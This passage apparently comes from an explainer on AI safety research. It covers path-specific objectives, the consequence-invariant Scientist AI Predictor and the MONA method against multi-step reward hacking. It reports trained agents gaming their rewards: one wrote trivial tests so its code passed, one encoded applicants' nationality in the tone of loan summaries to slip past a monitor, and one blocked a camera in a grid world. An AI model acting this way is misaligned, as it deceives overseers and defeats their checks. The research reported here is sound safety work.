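Each recommender, a small neural network, still learned by gradient descent from what users clicked on. The path-specific objective changed only the score that decided which recommenders to copy, since this is where the incentive to shift preferences comes from. That score used substitute preferences, which the researchers obtained in three ways:

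| Default | Preferences used in the selection score |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed state | Users' preferences at the start |
| Policy baseline | Preferences simulated under random recommendations |
| State baseline | Preferences in which each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |

All three reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary population-based training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was about the same, so the recommenders didn't reduce drift just by making worse recommendations. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers intended. The extra calculation increased training time by less than 15%.

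Context swapping looked effective at first in this experiment, because moving between environments slowed the recommenders' learning. Later it made them more accurate, and preferences drifted further. This fits how the simulation produces drift. Users become more interested in whatever they see, so a recommender that correctly identifies a user's favourite topic and keeps showing it strengthens that preference.

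Even recommenders that chose articles at random caused some drift. Comparing them with the path-specific and ordinary recommenders roughly separates the sources of drift. The drift under random recommendations comes from showing people anything at all. The path-specific recommenders caused more drift when they showed the same topics repeatedly, as accurate recommenders do. Ordinary recommenders of similar accuracy caused still more, and this difference is due to the incentive. A path-specific objective can remove only the drift due to the incentive, so a designer who wants to reduce drift further would need something else, such as an influence penalty.

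Farquhar and colleagues computed an "oracle" return for the ice-cream agent but not for this experiment, because they didn't know what would be desirable for users' preferences. The experiment therefore shows that preferences changed less, but not whether users were better off.

The simulation also tests the objective under unusually good conditions. It stores preferences and loyalty as separate numbers, and the chance of a click depends on preferences alone, so the researchers could replace the preferences in the selection score and know exactly how often users would have clicked. A real company would have to learn how clicks depend on preferences from records in which tastes, loyalty and knowledge change together, and Armstrong and Gorman's problem arises there. The simulation also can't be used to estimate how much a real recommender changes people's preferences, because its designers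 chose the rate at which interest grows. It does show that the incentive can add to the drift, and that removing it can reduce the drift without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate.

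## Keeping real outcomes out of the training signal

To score an output with a path-specific objective, designers need to know what would have happened under the default. They have to get that outcome from withheld forecasts, a simulator or a learned model, and each source can fail. They could instead train the system only on events that were over before it gave any answers, so that nothing it later publishes can affect its score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor this way and calls the training consequence-invariant.

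### A predictor trained on a fixed dataset

Their system, the Scientist AI Predictor, takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability Q(y | x) that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad prior beliefs $P_0$ and updating on a fixed dataset $D_n$ of n records:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

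The training objective J(Q) measures how far the Predictor is from this target. It is zero when Q matches $P_n$ on every query and positive otherwise.

The records separate facts from claims. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The dataset records that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the product is safe. The aim is a system that explains what people say without imitating them or adopting their goals. So far the Predictor is only a design. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the process that labels the records, but they give no finished algorithm and report no training runs.

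The central requirement is that training and checkpoint selection must not favour a predictor because of the effects its answers have once published, whether developers have observed those effects or only predict or hope for them. This covers the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing among checkpoints (the versions saved during training).

The rule also has to cover choosing between checkpoints. In the bank example, suppose two checkpoints do equally well on the fixed dataset, but one gives the bank a 10% chance of failing and the other forecasts certain failure. A developer publishes forecasts from both for a while, then keeps the one with the lower error. The first has an expected loss of 0.158 and the second 0.05, so the developer keeps the second, which makes banks fail. Neither checkpoint learned from the effects of its forecasts, but the developer's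 choice rewarded those effects, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

Developers may later include observed outcomes as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a new training run. The next Predictor can then learn that gloomy forecasts lead to withdrawals. This training rewards the new Predictor for explaining the recorded failures without rewarding the old one for having caused them.

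### The requirement as a symmetry

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. They consider every way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. For a relabelling σ, let σQ be the predictor that answers each query as Q would answer the relabelled query. An objective is consequence-invariant if

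$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q) \quad \text{for every such } \sigma.$$

An objective that rewarded predictors for making a coin land heads would fail this test, because after the relabelling it would have to reward them for tails. The training updates must have the same symmetry, so a step from one predictor to another must be as likely as the corresponding step between their relabelled versions. Every σ leaves the posterior $P_n$ unchanged, since σ changes neither the prior nor the data.

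In their example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range comes true, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. Swapping left and right is one of the permitted relabellings, and a predictor that respects it must satisfy

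$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) + Q(\text{right} \mid -z) = 1,$$

where z is the marker's position. A predictor that wanted to bring the marker to +3 would forecast 3/4 at both 2 and −2, which adds up to 1.5, so the condition rules it out. It doesn't rule out steering towards 0, because forecasting 1/4 to the right of 0 and 3/4 to the left satisfies the equation.

Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the world has. In the bank example, failure and survival aren't equally likely, so no permitted relabelling swaps them, and the plain-language ban matters more than the symmetry. The formal requirement applies to the training process rather than to each predictor it produces, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues say the requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and leave its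 exact relation to the plain-language ban for later work.

### What the safety theorem bounds

Unlike a path-specific objective, the proposed system checks for side effects by passing the Predictor's answers through a guardrail before anyone sees them. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). If the rise reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. For example, suppose the harm is the bank's failure. Publishing a forecast of 10% raises its risk from 10% to 18.5%, which adds 0.71 to the log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the forecast.

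The guardrail only works if the Predictor estimates harm honestly. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor after t steps:

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

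The terms on the right-hand side come from sorting randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within a band. The bound holds because the dangerous share in every band after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times $R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all bands is too. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band, and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

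The theorem assumes that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, and the bound is useful only if the product is small. Nobody can compute either number directly. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$, because the training signal contains nothing that points towards dangerous predictors, but the proof does not use this property.

The argument about $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of making all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. They offer this figure only for a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network, which uses the same weights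 for every answer. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a hundred had that flaw, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least about 0.01 in some band. Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this in their appendix, where they write that dangerous predictors may be less rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

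The theorem also does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse an honest predictor. The wider safety argument depends on the separate assumption that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched $P_n$ perfectly.

### Choosing among forecasts that would each come true

Unlike a path-specific forecaster whose default is silence, the Scientist AI Predictor can estimate what would happen if people read a particular forecast. Write $\tilde Q$ for the published answer. Bengio and colleagues want a published forecast q to satisfy

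$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\, do(\tilde Q(y \mid x) = q)\big),$$

so that the Predictor still agrees with the forecast after taking its publication into account. For the bank, the only solution is 2/3, and publishing it raises the log-odds of failure by 2.89.

Other situations have several solutions. Suppose depositors panic only when the forecast probability of a bank failure is above 50%, and the bank fails with probability 10% without a panic and 90% with one. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both turn out correct, and both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

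Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warned in an earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), that a predictor free to choose among self-fulfilling answers could use that freedom to influence the world. One of their remedies was to ask the predictor what would happen if its answer had no effect, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. This is close to a path-specific objective with silence as the default. They noted a risk that the assumed scenario contradicts the training data, in which case the conditional probability is undefined and any answer satisfies the objective.

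In the 2026 design, the choice is made by the scaffold, ordinary code that queries the Predictor and selects what to publish. The scaffold must use explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, it may publish the forecast with the lower estimated harm, which here is 10%.

This does bring influence back, though not into the Predictor. The scaffold picks 10% because of what that forecast does to the bank, so the diagram of its decision contains the path

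$$\text{published forecast} \to \text{bank's fate} \to \text{estimated harm}.$$

By the graphical criterion, the scaffold can have an instrumental control incentive on the bank. Bengio and colleagues accept this and hold that any steering should happen in code people can read, not in the weights of a neural network.

That seems a good answer for a bank, since nearly everyone wants it to survive. It is less satisfying for an election in which forecasts of 45% and 55% for a candidate would each come true. Any rule for choosing between them helps one side, and political outcomes are the kind Farquhar and colleagues called delicate, because there is no acceptable way to rank them. Tossing a coin would remove the bias, but the forecast would still influence the election, so withholding it may be the only acceptable option.

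A rule can also look neutral but restore the original problem. If the bank fails 99% of the time in a panic, forecasts of 10% and 99% both come true, with expected errors of 0.09 and about 0.01. A scaffold that chose the forecast with the lower expected error would choose 99% and start the panic. Bengio and colleagues don't list this criterion among the acceptable ones, but a developer could easily add it.

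Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. This was true of the bank with a 30% risk, where a forecast from 20% to 80% brings a rescue that lowers the risk to 6%, and any other forecast leaves it at 30%. The scaffold may then publish the forecast with the smallest error. In whole percentages that is 19%, which is off by 11 points and leaves the bank without a rescue, while a forecast of 20% is off by 14 points but brings one. A rule based on consistency and a rule based on harm therefore lead to different outcomes for the bank, and whoever writes the scaffold has to choose between them.

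### MONA: ignoring later rewards

The Scientist AI design is for a predictor, but *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) applies a related restriction to agents that act over several steps. Sebastian Farquhar, first author of the paper on path-specific objectives, led the Google DeepMind team that developed it. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a plan that its designers wouldn't want and may not be able to detect.

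Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in state s to maximise the current reward plus expected later rewards, where $r_k$ is the reward k steps later and γ discounts the future:

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k r_k\Big].$$

MONA replaces the sum with an approval score:

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would be useful.

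The paper's Theorem 3.1 compares the two diagrams. Under ordinary training, an action $a_i$ reaches every later reward through a chain of states:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

By the graphical criterion, the agent can have a control incentive on every state and reward from step i onwards. Under MONA, the later states and rewards still occur, but the later rewards are no longer utility nodes for this action, and no path leads from any later state or reward to a utility node. The only paths from the action to a utility node go through the current state to either the immediate reward or the approval, so control incentives are possible only on those three variables. The theorem is stated as a claim that the agent *has* these incentives, but the criterion used in the proof establishes only that the diagram permits them.

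### Three experiments

The MONA team compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both the same rewards at each step. Two of the tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and lasted two steps.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting function also slightly increased its reward, which fell by 0.002 for every character of code. The MONA agent received less measured reward but did better on held-out tests the team had prepared.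 The pattern held across ten runs of each method. The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to improve it, and they think this instruction affected how it learned.

The second task was to judge loan applications. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. In the artificial data, the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

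The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored more, although its penalties from the monitor were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the team changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't change. The team ran each method five times.

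The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still used tone. The team thinks the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid world with no language model. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it detects the first box going in. The agent can push in both boxes if it first blocks the camera with one of them. The team used the expected future reward of a policy that behaves as intended as the approval signal. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over longer horizons blocked the camera. When the team added noise to the approval, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon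 to do the task well, but at some horizons they still performed well without hacking.

### Approval based on outcomes

MONA depends on where the approval comes from. In another loan experiment, the team scored each summary by whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision from it. The agent being trained couldn't coordinate with its own later step, since the frozen copy made the decision. Yet it soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the copy responded to the tone. The approval had reopened a path from the summary through a decision to the loan outcome.

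Avoiding observed outcomes isn't always enough, because a sufficiently good forecast of an outcome can do the same damage. *MONA* gives the example of an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary, predict a high reward and bid up the price, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. The paper therefore ranks ways of producing approval. At one end, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, which is very safe but restrictive. At the other, the overseer plays out the whole episode and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

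Restricting approval to what the overseer understands can keep a system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. AlphaGo would probably never have learned that move under MONA. The team doesn't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and correcting bad behaviour is enough.

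Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world and confirmed the published contrast from the original team's released data, without repeating the full training runs. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, against 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. Heath also ran small trials in which a trained classifier supplied the approval, as an imperfect overseer would. None led to strong reward hacking, but the best agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These trials used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may have been too poorly trained to find the hack. Heath used no language models, so the coding and loan results still rest on the original runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024.

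### The gap between the objective and the trained model

All these methods change what training rewards, but they don't directly control what a neural network learns. Two networks can give the same answers throughout training and behave differently afterwards, and one of them may have a goal that training never rewarded. This also applies to systems trained on a path-specific objective.

*MONA* concedes that the method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't carry out multi-step hacks. A language model may have goals from earlier training, and a developer may have given it a "character" that pursues hacks for its own reasons. An agent can also carry out the first half of a hack because that half happens to look good in the short term, and then learn to finish it. The team argues that hacks found by accident are much less dangerous than ones found by optimisation, since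 a plan that looks good but does harm over many steps is hard to find by luck.

Another experiment tested whether MONA can remove a bad habit that an agent already has. In the grid world, MONA trained an agent that always blocked the camera to stop doing so, in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour. This is encouraging because it shows that MONA can remove the hack as well as keep agents from discovering it. But the habit showed up in every episode, and the approval score came from an ideal policy that would never block the camera. A goal that affected behaviour only after training would not have lowered the agent's reward, so the experiment is not evidence that MONA would remove such a goal.

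Bengio and colleagues go further and try to make such goals unlikely from the start. They would train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from a language model that has learned to imitate people. In their 2025 paper, they also argue that a theory of the world containing a hidden agent takes longer to write down. Every extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. They also expect hidden planning to use up computation that the network needs for prediction. But the argument about length concerns the theories that the network is supposed to weigh, and the network itself might contain planning machinery that appears in none of them.

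The 2026 paper addresses this worry by having the Predictor justify its answers with explicit natural-language statements and estimate the probability of each. A hidden agent would have to show up in those statements or distort the Predictor's answers in a coordinated way. Such distortion raises the loss and, according to the theorem, should be rare. Bengio and colleagues admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, since some of its internal representations may never appear in words.

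Their reply is only as strong as the case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$. To predict people well, a network has to work out how they plan, so training may favour networks with a general ability to plan. If that ability also makes a network more likely to be dangerous, training will raise the dangerous share even if it doesn't reward real-world consequences. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental correlations of this kind and expect them to be weak, but nobody has carried out the training runs in question. They suggest testing this by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it.
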